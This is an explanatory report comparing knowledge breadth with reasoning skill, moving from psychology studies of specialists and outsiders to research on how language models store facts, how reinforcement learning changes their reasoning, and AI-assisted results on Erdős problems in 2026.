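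Later studies found the same pattern in other fields. Among 155 students with varying experience of poker, knowledge of the game accounted for about 36% of the differences in skills such as judging the strength of a hand, and working memory added another 7%. Among pianists playing unfamiliar music at sight, practice accounted for 45% of the differences in performance, and working memory added another 7.4%. Neither study found that working memory mattered less for people with more knowledge or practice. These results count against the idea that knowledge makes general ability irrelevant, though knowledge and practice accounted for much more of the differences than working memory did. Working memory is related to reasoning skill but isn't the same thing, so a test of reasoning might have added more or less than 7%.

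Hambrick, Macnamara and colleagues (2016), in *Beyond Born versus Made*, found that deliberate practice, meaning activities designed to improve performance, explained about 34% of the reliable differences in chess skill and 30% in music. General ability could explain some of the remaining two thirds or so, but so could personality, starting age and the quality of teaching.

### How ability can turn into knowledge

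All these comparisons set knowledge against ability, but ability may also help people gain knowledge. According to Raymond Cattell's investment theory, people build crystallized intelligence by using fluid ability to learn. If two people have similar interest and opportunity, the one who reasons better learns more from the same lesson. Results from the American armed forces fit this theory, since scores on general ability tests correlate at about 0.50 with success in job training. They don't prove it, because good schooling could raise both test scores and training success.

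If Cattell was right, a study that compares people with equal knowledge will underestimate how much fluid ability contributed to their performance. Suppose one standard deviation of fluid ability adds 0.5 standard deviations of knowledge, and each standard deviation of knowledge adds 0.7 standard deviations of performance. Suppose fluid ability also adds 0.1 standard deviations of performance directly, by helping people with the problem in front of them. Its total effect is then 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.45. A researcher who holds knowledge constant sees only the 0.1 and may attribute the other 0.35 to knowledge alone.

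The larger of the two figures matters to an employer choosing trainees, who have most of their learning ahead of them. The direct effect is more relevant to predicting how an expert will handle a new problem tomorrow, because the expert's knowledge is already fixed.

### Giving specialists and outsiders the same problem

Correlations between people can't easily isolate the direct effect of general ability. Another approach is to give the same unfamiliar problem to specialists in the field, experienced researchers from another field, and students. Skills that both groups of researchers show and the students lack should come from general training or ability, while skills that only the specialists show should come from knowledge of the field.

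James Voss, Sherman Tyler and Laurie Yengo (1983) asked participants to imagine that they ran the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture and to say how they would raise crop production after several poor years. The four groups were political scientists who specialised in the Soviet Union, political scientists who worked on other regions, chemistry professors, and undergraduates taking a course on Soviet domestic policy.

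Both groups of political scientists spent a long time working out what the problem was, and then proposed a few abstract solutions. The chemists and undergraduates hardly analysed the problem and proposed many concrete measures. Only the Soviet specialists backed their solutions with long chains of argument. Political scientists without knowledge of the Soviet Union argued as briefly as the students, which counts against using the length of an argument to measure reasoning skill. The chemists may have been excellent reasoners who lacked the relevant facts.

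Schraagen (1990), in *How experts solve a novel problem within their domain of expertise*, asked people to design a study of what drinkers taste in Coca-Cola compared with two rival colas. The participants were four researchers who specialised in the senses, three experienced experimenters from other areas of psychology, three graduate students and nine undergraduates. On average, the specialists proposed 4.2 designs, the other experimenters 3.0 and the undergraduates 1.0. Both experienced groups worked in a regular order, from understanding the question to choosing a type of study and filling in its details. Schraagen could not distinguish the undergraduates' moves between these steps from chance.

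Yet the experimenters from other areas produced much weaker designs than the specialists. Their plans were logical, but practical problems made them unlikely to work. The published version of the study, *How experts solve a novel problem in experimental design* (1993), concludes that the form of their reasoning was intact but its content suffered because they lacked knowledge of the field.

### Schunn and Anderson's simulated laboratory

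*The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning* (Schunn and Anderson, 1999) is the most detailed study of this kind. Its participants were four psychologists who studied memory, six social and developmental psychologists, and 30 Carnegie Mellon undergraduates. They worked on what causes the spacing effect, in which people remember material better when they spread out their study sessions. The two groups of psychologists had similar careers, averaging 41 and 36 journal articles, but the memory researchers had published an average of about 20 works on memory, compared with 1.5 for the others.

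All participants read about two possible explanations. In the first, memories become linked to the surroundings and mood in which a person studies. Spread-out sessions create more varied links, one of which is likely to match the conditions of the test. In the second, the mind is slower to forget information it has met at long intervals, because it may need that information again after a long time. Participants had about 40 minutes to test these theories in a computer simulation of a memory laboratory. For each experiment, they chose values for six variables, such as the time between sessions and the type of test, predicted the results and then saw them.

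Schunn and Anderson scored 13 skills and classified each by writing it as an if-then rule. A rule that required facts about memory research counted as specific, and one that would work in other sciences counted as general. One general skill is holding a variable constant when it has no bearing on the theories. Knowing that the delay before the test should be in the same range as the time between study sessions is a specific skill.

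| Measure | Memory researchers | Other psychologists | Students with higher maths scores | Students with lower maths scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the theories while designing an experiment | 100% | 100% | 64% | 6% |
| Average rate of breaking basic rules for choosing values | 0% | 0% | 38% | 33% |
| Judged at least one theory on opinion alone | 0% | 0% | 39% | 33% |
| Ran an experiment with nearly all answers right or nearly all wrong | 0% | 17% | 14% | 25% |

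Both groups of psychologists scored very high and about equally on the ten general skills together, far above the students. On the three specific skills, the memory researchers did much better than everyone else, and the other psychologists did no better than the students. General skill without specialist knowledge was also not enough to solve the problem reliably. The simulated results clearly ruled out the theory about surroundings and mood, and all four memory researchers concluded this, but a much smaller share of the other participants did.

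Schunn and Anderson argue that the psychologists' advantage over the students did not come from general reasoning ability, because students with higher and lower maths scores differed little on the general skills overall. This conclusion is less secure than their main result. Even the lower group scored above the national median in mathematics, so the range of ability could have been too narrow to reveal its effect. The two groups of students also differed greatly on the most basic skill, using the theories to design an experiment. The comparison between the two groups of psychologists is also weak evidence that they were equal, since with four people in one group and six in the other, it would miss all but large differences.

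The general skills are mostly learned methods, such as varying only the factors relevant to the theories. This report counts them as knowledge breadth, though they apply to far more problems than facts about memory do. The experiment therefore separates narrow knowledge from widely useful knowledge more clearly than it separates knowledge from reasoning skill. A psychologist still needs some reasoning to see how a familiar design rule fits an unfamiliar subject, but the scores don't measure that reasoning separately.

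### How far skills transfer between fields

Memory research and social psychology are closely related, so Harrison and Schunn (2004), in *The transfer of logically general scientific reasoning skills*, used fields that were further apart and gave every participant a task in each. The participants were 11 graduate students in biology, 17 in industrial psychology and 33 undergraduates. One task was to find out how six variables, such as water temperature and acidity, affected the growth of a bacterium that causes sores on fish. The other had the same structure but concerned how managers' characteristics affected their appraisals of employees.

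The graduate students did as well outside their field as inside it, and better than the undergraduates on most measures. Ideally, they would have changed one variable at a time between experiments. They changed an average of 1.23, compared with 1.42 for undergraduates. They also explored a wider range of values, and more of them used their notes to keep track of hypotheses. Because each graduate student ran experiments in both fields, differences in intelligence between biologists and psychologists can't explain the result.

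The tasks gave specialists little chance to use their knowledge, however. The computer supplied all six variables, and anyone could learn their effects by running enough experiments. Graduate students drew no more accurate conclusions in their own field than in the other, which suggests that knowledge of the field hardly mattered. Harrison and Schunn had also reversed the usual effect of one variable in each task, but specialists' knowledge neither clearly misled nor clearly helped them. The study shows that experimental method can transfer between two sciences when the task supplies most of the facts. In Schraagen's cola problem, where participants had to supply the practical knowledge themselves, outsiders did much worse.

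Skills transfer less well between fields that share fewer methods. Zeitz (1990), in *On the Domain Specificity of Expertise in an Ill-Structured Domain*, found that experts in literature outperformed novices on literary texts but not on a scientific one. This fits a theory that Mark Singley and John Anderson proposed in 1989, that a skill transfers only to the extent that both tasks use it. Even when two fields share a skill, people may need knowledge of the new field to recognize when to use it. For instance, good scientists follow up surprising results, but someone who doesn't know what to expect in a field won't notice when a result is surprising.

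### Using these designs to test a model

Harrison and Schunn's design would be the most useful to copy. Researchers could take two copies of the same language model, train one further on biology and the other on industrial psychology, and give both copies both tasks. This comparison would be better controlled than the original, because the copies would start with identical abilities. The tasks would have to require facts that the simulation doesn't supply, or specialist knowledge would again be of no use. The extra training could also change how a copy reasons, so the researchers would need to test both copies on a task unrelated to either field.

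Researchers could also apply Schunn and Anderson's scoring to AI models. A simulated laboratory can record every experiment a model runs, so researchers could score its method separately from its final answer. Chi and colleagues' problems that differ only in the last question could show whether a model responds to the principle or to the wording. The low correlations between scores on different medical cases suggest that a handful of problems is too few to judge a model's skill in any field.

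Comparing specialists with outsiders is harder with models, because a large general model is rarely an outsider. Social psychologists make a good comparison group because most of them have read little memory research. A general model's training data, drawn from across the internet, probably covers the spacing effect and possibly includes the published studies that use it as a test problem. Schunn and Anderson could estimate people's knowledge from what those people had published, but researchers studying a model have to measure its knowledge or control it through training.

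Running a model 30 times also differs from testing 30 students, who each have a separate history of learning. The runs all use the same weights, so they measure how much the model's answers vary by chance, not how general a result is. Researchers cannot rely on a model's chain of thought as Schraagen relied on people thinking aloud, because Gekhman and colleagues found that a model's recall could improve even when its written thoughts were only a repeated filler sentence.

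Investment theory's assumption that knowledge reflects the ability used to acquire it fails most seriously for language models. People have limited time to learn, so a person who knows a great deal has probably learned quickly, and broad knowledge is some evidence of reasoning skill. This is one reason vocabulary tests work fairly well as intelligence tests for people with similar schooling. A language model can train on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so the same score on a knowledge test is much weaker evidence that it reasons well.

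## How language models store facts and carry out reasoning

A language model holds its facts and its methods in the same weights, so researchers can't take out a separate store of facts to see how well it reasons without them. But they can follow part of what happens inside a model when it recalls one fact or combines several, and they have found training choices that help either recall or reasoning much more than the other.

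### How a model recalls a fact

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks that build up a list of numbers for each token in the text. Beckmann and Queloz explain that every block adds to this list without erasing what is already there. Each block contains an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which works on one token at a time and adds related information from the weights. In the phrase "Michael Jordan plays", attention layers connect the surname with the first name, and feed-forward layers can then supply the sport. More than two thirds of a model's weights are in its feed-forward layers.

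In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues showed that a feed-forward layer works like a memory made of keys and values. If x is the list of numbers for the current token, the layer computes roughly

output = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + … + f(x · kₙ) vₙ.

Each key k is a stored pattern, and x · k measures how well the current input matches it. The function f lets strong matches through and suppresses weak ones. Each value v is what the layer adds when its key matches. Some keys match the name Michael Jordan, and their values make "basketball" a more likely next word. Each time the fact that Jordan played basketball appears in the training text, the training algorithm slightly adjusts these keys and values, along with other weights, to make the right word more probable.

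Editing experiments support this account. Kevin Meng and colleagues changed individual facts in a model by altering the feed-forward weights in its middle layers. But a model represents far more people, places and properties than there are numbers in each list, so their representations overlap. Recalling one fact therefore also weakly activates others, which can obscure a fact that is weakly stored.

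### How much a model can store

Researchers measure storage in bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of an institution's founding year. If it could be any of about 500 years, it takes about 9 bits to store (2⁹ = 512). A model cannot save this space by reasoning, because nothing else it knows implies the year.

In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented facts, so they knew exactly how much information there was to learn. They estimate that a model can store 2 bits per parameter, or weight. A model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which by their estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on random data, which contain no patterns to learn, and estimated about 3.6 bits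 per parameter. They also found that models memorised individual items until their capacity was full, then memorised less as they began to generalise, so a shortage of storage may push a model towards general methods.

These figures suggest that a model needs twice the parameters to hold twice the facts. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* They trained one-layer transformers on random facts, showing each fact up to 40,000 times, and searched for the narrowest network that could learn them all. Across sets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the width needed (how many numbers represent each token) grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts.

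However, a model's storage includes more than its width. Each network also had a table with a separate list of numbers for every entity and relation in the facts, and this table grew with the number of facts. The result therefore doesn't show that a fixed number of parameters can hold exponentially more random facts. It does suggest that earlier experiments underestimated capacity because they trained too briefly or with poorly chosen settings, although no ordinary training run shows a model an obscure fact 40,000 times.

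### Why models learn rare facts late

Language models store more knowledge when they see each fact more often in training. Basareh and colleagues report that Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after seeing it 100 times.

Suppose for simplicity that a model needs 1,000 exposures to learn a fact. If the fact appears once in every 10 million tokens, the model will have learned it after 10 billion tokens. A fact that appears once in every 10 billion tokens takes 10 trillion, so a model trained on 5 trillion never learns it. Real models have no fixed threshold, but the same arithmetic explains why they learn rare facts late in training or not at all.

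In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) measured how recall depends on frequency in fully trained models. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the references against databases. The topics ranged from those with fewer than 50 published works to those with millions. For 16 models with known sizes, a formula based only on the number of parameters and the number of works on the topic accounted for 60% of the variation in the quality of the references. Within single model families, it accounted for 74% to 94%.

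Smith and colleagues explain the pattern as a signal-to-noise ratio. Each appearance of a fact in training strengthens its signal, while a larger model has more room to store facts separately, which reduces the noise from overlap. In the Llama family, a tenfold increase in parameters added about 0.22 to a quality score that runs from 0 to 1. A tenfold increase in published works on a topic added only about 0.08 across the model families. Larger models therefore recall more mainly because they retain facts that smaller models were also trained on but did not retain.

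### How a model works through several steps

Suppose a model has learned that Ana's teacher is Ben and that Ben's teacher is Carla, and a user asks who taught Ana's teacher. To answer without writing any intermediate steps, the model has to recall Ben in one block and then use that result in a later block to recall Carla. If the weights that link Ben to Carla are in an earlier block, the model has already run that block by the time it recalls Ben. If the model first writes "Ben" in a chain of thought, the next pass can use the name starting in the first block.

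A model can also get more steps by sending the numbers through the same blocks several times before it produces a token. This looping adds computation but no parameters, so it can show whether a model lacks storage or steps. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) tested looped and ordinary models on tasks that need storage and tasks that need more steps. In the storage test, the models had to memorise the details of up to 500,000 invented people, and both kinds of model stored about 2 bits per parameter.

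The reasoning task required the models to work out expressions such as (a × b) + c, keep only the remainder after division by 23, and give the answer without writing any steps. The table shows their accuracy on the longest expressions in each of three versions of the task.

| Model | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, used once | 21.5% | 8.4% | 7.5% |
| The same 2 layers, used six times | 98.1% | 96.3% | 78.0% |
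| 12 separate layers, used once | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |

The model with 12 separate layers did worse than the looped one at every length, even though it does as much computation and has about six times as many weights in its layers. Looping greatly improved performance on the multi-step task but left storage unchanged. This separates reasoning from storage more clearly than ordinary benchmarks can, though the models were tiny and the tasks artificial.

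### Training choices that favour facts or reasoning

Larger experiments with more natural tasks support the same conclusion. The number of operations needed to train a model is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of computation can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. For example, 6 × 10¹⁸ operations can train a model of 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or one of 200 million parameters on 5 billion tokens.

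In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) looked for the best way to divide training compute between parameters and data for different skills. They trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets spanning a 500-fold range, and tested them on 19 datasets of factual questions and programming tasks. The best split for factual questions used more parameters than the usual optimum, which developers calculate from general text, while the best split for programming used more data.

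Roberts and colleagues tested whether the training text, which was 58% fact-rich material and only 20% code, might have been the cause by varying these shares at the smallest budget. The training text did matter, since a larger share of code raised the best model size for programming. But when the relevant material made up the same share of the text for both kinds of task, factual questions still needed more parameters on average. They suggest that this is because facts are harder to compress than code. A model can use one rule of a programming language in thousands of programs, but it has to store each founding year separately.

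Programming is an imperfect stand-in for reasoning because it also requires recalling languages and libraries. Roberts and colleagues chose it partly to avoid defining reasoning.

In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) used mathematics as well as code. In a mixture-of-experts model, each feed-forward layer consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. Developers can therefore add storage with hardly any extra computation per token. Sparsity is the share of experts that are unused for each token, so a model that uses 2 of its 64 experts has a sparsity of about 97%.

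The researchers trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer, 2 to 16 of them active for each token, all on the same 125 billion tokens. Adding experts kept improving the models' predictions of their training text and their scores on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose at first and then fell. Reasoning was best at around 20 training tokens per parameter, or about 6 billion total parameters for this amount of text. At the same ratio of tokens to parameters, models that used more experts per token reasoned better.

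The decline is probably because spreading a fixed amount of text over more experts gives each expert less to train on. Reinforcement learning and taking the most common of 128 answers both raised the mathematics scores, but neither removed the decline. Programming tests showed a similar pattern. Since all the models were trained on the same amount of text, the experiment doesn't show that today's leading models have too many experts. Nakamura and colleagues expect that more training text could shift the best design towards greater sparsity.

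The number of parameters needed to reach a given score on standard benchmarks has halved about every three and a half months, but Li found no similar improvement in factual recall. Li asked models 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity. If recall had improved at the same rate as benchmark performance, accuracy at a fixed model size would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 models, it rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted recall better than the number active for each token, which fits Nakamura and colleagues' results.

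Li's questions somewhat favour large models because Li dropped any question that a more capable reference model missed and a less capable one answered. This makes the link between size and recall look stronger than it is. The filter doesn't obviously explain why newer models recalled hardly any more than older ones of the same size. Better training methods seem to have improved reasoning without adding much capacity to store facts.

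### Looking for the difference inside a model

If recall and reasoning work differently, the difference might be visible while a model answers. To look for it, Wang and colleagues sorted 24 benchmarks by how much a model must transform what it recalls, classifying eight as knowledge and sixteen as reasoning. They scored 16 models on these benchmarks but examined the internal workings of only one to three, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

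For each of 24 benchmarks, researchers measured how widely one model spread its attention over a question and what share of its internal numbers were close to zero. This share varied considerably between benchmarks, but much of the variation came from how the questions ended. Adding "Answer:" to every question greatly changed how the benchmarks ranked on this share. In the early layers, the share did not differ significantly between knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, with or without the added text.

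Probes gave a clearer result. A probe is a simple classifier, used here to predict the right option from a model's internal numbers before the model had written anything. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe beat a constant guess by 69 percentage points on SciQ, a set of science questions that mostly need recall. The gain was 18 points on a logic benchmark and 11 on a mathematics benchmark. In two other models, the probes hardly beat guessing on logic and mathematics. This pattern would be expected if a model can often recall a fact immediately but has to work out a solution. However, the contrast depends heavily on SciQ, because the gain on a second knowledge benchmark, about biomedicine, was only 22 points, not much more than on logic.

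Across all 16 models, knowledge scores also rose more consistently with model size than reasoning scores did. Asking for a chain of thought raised the reasoning scores of 14 models and the knowledge scores of nine, but only the gain in reasoning was statistically significant. Gekhman and colleagues found that thinking did help recall, but their models had to produce the answer, while most of the knowledge benchmarks here were multiple choice.

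Multiple-choice options also let models pick the most plausible answer instead of deriving one and checking whether it is listed. When Wang and colleagues replaced the right option with "none of the above", making that the correct answer, accuracy typically fell by about 35 percentage points. Adding the same words as an extra wrong option lowered accuracy by only about 1 point, so models had often been relying on plausibility. This happened on a mathematics benchmark as well as on SciQ, which means a high score on a reasoning benchmark does not prove that a model reasoned.

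Wang and colleagues describe their results as associations that may partly reflect the wording of questions and answer options. They do not claim to have found separate mechanisms for knowledge and reasoning. They did not switch off parts of the network or change their activity to see how the answers were affected, which would be needed to show that a part causes one or the other.

### Reasoning as stored procedure

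One could object that all these experiments compare two kinds of stored material. A model learns how to solve equations from its training text, just as it learns the capital of Peru, so its reasoning might only be recall of procedures.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Laura Ruis and colleagues investigated where language models learn procedures for reasoning. They estimated how strongly each of five million training documents influenced the answers that models with 7 and 35 billion parameters gave to factual questions and simple mathematics problems. The most influential documents for a factual question often contained the answer. Those for a mathematics problem usually didn't, but many showed how to solve that type of problem with formulas or code. The same documents also tended to influence the answers to other problems that needed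 the same method.

This supports half of the objection, since the models did learn their methods from documents. It also counts against the idea that they memorised the solutions, though the five million documents were only a sample, and the answers could have been elsewhere in the training text. Stored methods, like the psychologists' rules for designing experiments, are part of knowledge breadth, but a model still needs reasoning skill to combine them in ways it hasn't stored.

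The arithmetic task for looped models shows how much computation can add to memorised facts. Each operation has only 23 × 23, or 529, possible pairs of numbers, and even a small model can memorise all the results. An expression with 24 operations contains 25 numbers, which can be chosen in 23²⁵ ways, or about 10³⁴. No model could store that many answers. The looped model that got 78% of these expressions right had learned a small table and a procedure from training, but it had to compute each answer.

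Most real problems are less clear-cut, because nobody knows which combinations of steps a large model has already met.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers greatly improves the mathematics scores of a base model, meaning one that has only been pretrained. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives the model new reasoning ability or draws out ability it already had.

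The main evidence for the second view comes from giving both models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it solves it at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models on a single attempt, but that the base models often caught up or overtook them when both had many attempts. They concluded that reinforcement learning did not extend what a model could solve. On this view, it replaces some search volume, because the trained model needs fewer attempts to find solutions that the base model would eventually have found.

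Chen, Zheng and colleagues argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) that this comparison is biased against the trained model. Training typically samples eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is right, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and a model with that rate is already almost certain to succeed within 256 attempts. Further training on the problem can't improve this result, but it concentrates the model on fewer approaches, which can leave it unable to solve other problems. In one run, between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, single-attempt accuracy on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

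Chen and colleagues also tracked individual problems. Some that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but a larger number stopped being solvable, so an overall decline can hide real gains. When they trained only on problems that had gone unsolved in eight attempts, the model solved more problems on difficult benchmarks within 256 attempts than its base model did. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends that researchers report which problems a model loses in training as well as its final score.

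But a model with a success rate of one in 1,000 would fail all 256 attempts about 77% of the time, so 256 failures don't prove that a problem was beyond the base model. A model can also become able to solve a problem without learning a new kind of step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning makes existing steps more reliable, which lets the model complete longer chains. If a problem takes 40 steps and training raises the chance of getting each one right from 80% to 95%, the chance of solving the problem rises from about 0.013% to 13%. The base model would probably fail 256 times in a row, while the trained model would need about eight attempts on average.

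Whether this counts as new ability depends partly on the definition. If reasoning skill includes carrying out several steps correctly, the trained model in this example has more of it, although it has learned no new step.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues examined which parts of an answer reinforcement learning improves in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026). They used a base model with 4 billion parameters and 120 problems from the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. At each position, they compared the base model's most likely next token with the trained version's. Where the two differed, at about 4% of positions, they inserted the trained model's token, and the base model wrote the rest.

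| How the answer was written | Accuracy on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with the word "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same start, with the base model's own top choice where the two models differed | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's choice where the two differed | 18.4% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

Taking 4% of the tokens from the trained model and the rest from the base model recovered about 90% of the gain from training. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35%. These results suggest that the base model could already carry out most of the individual steps. With 256 attempts, the mixed version solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%, so the mixed version kept some of the variety that training removes.

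The 4% figure understates the contribution of training. The mixed answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the trained model supplied about 250 tokens per answer, and each one affected everything the base model wrote afterwards. Simpler substitutes for the trained model's choices, such as inserting words like "Wait" by fixed rules or favouring answers to which the base model already gave a high probability, worked much less well. The trained model had learned which step to take next, which is a large part of reasoning skill.

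The experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues used models with at most 8 billion parameters, trained mainly on mathematics problems. They don't establish what much longer reinforcement learning does for the largest models. Reinforcement learning can also teach a system things it didn't already know, as it did with AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself.

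## How broad knowledge can outdo any single expert, and what the mathematical results of 2026 show

Even without reinforcement learning, a language model that learns to imitate human text can outperform each of the people who wrote it, because it can combine what many of them know. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways this can happen: averaging out people's errors, relying on the right expert for each question, and combining facts that no single person knows all of.

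### Three ways to outperform every source

To test these, Abreu and colleagues took a network of real facts from the public database Wikidata and replaced the names with invented ones. They simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and held false beliefs about others. Each expert wrote paragraphs with sentences such as "The sibling of Nerythra is Glyndorath", and the researchers trained a small language model on these paragraphs. Because the names were fictional, the model could not have learned the facts anywhere else.

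Errors average out when experts make different mistakes. In one experiment, each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts, yet the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. For a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the right answer while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones, so the right answer was usually the most common. The model gained from this only if it always gave its most probable answer. When it chose among answers in proportion to their probability, it did about as well as a single expert. In an earlier study of chess, a model that imitated players rated 1000 reached about 1500 for the same reason.

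Averaging doesn't help when most people share a misconception, but a model can still do well if people write mainly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of medical ones correctly, and a doctor does the reverse. Each averages 60% across the two subjects. If both write equally often about both subjects, a model that imitates the mixture also answers 60% correctly. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, the model gets 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%, or 78%.

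Abreu and colleagues prove a general condition for two experts, a and b. Let r be an expert's chance of answering a question correctly and g that expert's share of the text about it. A model that imitates the mixture can beat both experts only if

average of (rₐ − r_b) × (gₐ − g_b) > 0.

The average is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 when the lawyer and doctor write mostly about their own subjects, and zero when they write equally about both. In the matching experiment, some experts knew only 1% of the facts, but when enough of them wrote mostly about what they knew, the model's accuracy came close to 100%.

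In both cases, at least one expert already had the answer, so the model gains breadth of knowledge. Combining facts can produce answers that no expert had. One expert might know who is president of Crystalia, and another might know who that president's spouse is. The researchers trained a model on single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts whose parts both came from the same expert. They then asked it two-step questions that needed facts from two experts.

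| How the answer was produced | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing the most common answer of the right type | 20% |
| Model answering directly | 34% |
| Model answering directly, after training on more varied wording | 37% |
| Model naming the intermediate person or thing first | 62% |

The model recalled single facts almost perfectly, so most of its failures came from not combining what it knew. Abreu and colleagues point out that once the intermediate step is written down, the problem again becomes finding the right expert for each fact. A model with wide knowledge can therefore give answers that none of its sources contained, even though each step is easy.

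However, these questions specified which facts to combine, which researchers usually have to work out themselves. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

### Joining separate literatures

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, made a medical discovery in 1986 by reading alone. It concerned Raynaud's disease, in which cold or stress cuts off blood flow to the fingers and toes. One group of papers reported that patients tended to have thick blood, platelets that clumped easily and blood vessels that narrowed too readily. Another group reported that fish oil reduced all three problems. The two groups hardly cited each other, and nobody had published the obvious suggestion that fish oil might help. In a small controlled trial in 1989, fish oil lengthened the time that patients could tolerate cold, but not if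 their symptoms came from another disease.

Swanson's inference was about as simple as finding the spouse of Crystalia's president, but first he had to bring the right two literatures together. If medicine had 10,000 specialised literatures, there would be about 50 million pairs. A person who knew 200 of these literatures could compare 19,900 pairs, or 0.04% of the total. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of literatures, so someone who knew twice as many could compare about four times as many pairs.

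Language models have read most of these literatures, which led the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel to ask why they hadn't found many such links. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* repeated his question in February 2025. Patel said that models had memorised nearly all of human knowledge without making one new connection that led to a discovery. He thought a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would surely have noticed, say, that two things cause the same symptom. The economist Alex Tabarrok, who writes the blog with Tyler Cowen, had joked in 2023 that the models had probably made discoveries and nobody had asked them. By 2025 Tabarrok was less sure, and Patel said he had heard no good answers.

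One likely reason is that a model can store two facts without recalling them together. Abreu and colleagues' model had stored nearly all the single facts but still failed most two-step questions when it answered directly. Models in early 2025 were also only beginning to write long chains of thought, and few people had used them to search through possible connections. In medicine, even a good suggestion needs a trial. A mathematician can check a proof without an experiment, and a computer can check it if someone writes it in a language such as Lean. This makes mathematics a good field for testing what models can do with all the knowledge they have stored.

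### Old answers to Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, and the British mathematician Thomas Bloom lists over a thousand of them on his website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that "open" on his website meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing solutions by searching the published literature, and Weil deleted the announcement.

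GPT-5 had not combined anything or proved anything new, but the search was useful. Old papers often state a problem in different terms, so recognising a solution takes some knowledge of the field.

The same mistake happened again at Christmas. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, posted an AI proof that they believed was the first of its kind. Within hours, another user found that Erdős had solved the problem himself in 1977. On 4 January 2026, they got a solution to another problem from GPT-5.2 Pro, and nobody could find an earlier one. That month, a team led by Google DeepMind reported testing its system on 700 problems listed as open. The system solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more, so about two thirds of its successes were solutions that already existed.

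For a February challenge called First Proof, mathematicians chose ten research questions whose answers were unlikely to be in any training data, and gave entrants a week to solve them. Models solved over half, with varying amounts of human help, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The models probably weren't recalling finished proofs, though they could still have used methods from their training data.

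### The unit distance conjecture

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

Erdős's best arrangement, from 1946, was a square grid with carefully chosen spacing. For example, 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so if neighbouring points are 1/√65 apart, each point well inside the grid is exactly one unit from 16 others, compared with four when the spacing is 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better and that the number of unit distances grows only slightly faster than n, eventually falling below n^(1+ε) for any ε above zero. Mathematicians had proved only that it grows no faster than about n^1.333.

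OpenAI's model built a grid in a space with many dimensions and projected it onto the plane. It used algebraic integers, a generalisation of whole numbers, which allow more unit distances among the same number of points. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* explains that a person would have needed to know algebraic number theory and also care about this geometry problem, a rare combination. The mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that the number of unit distances can grow at least as fast as n^1.014. The gain is small (n^0.014 is about 1.2 when n is a million), but any fixed exponent above 1 disproves the conjecture.

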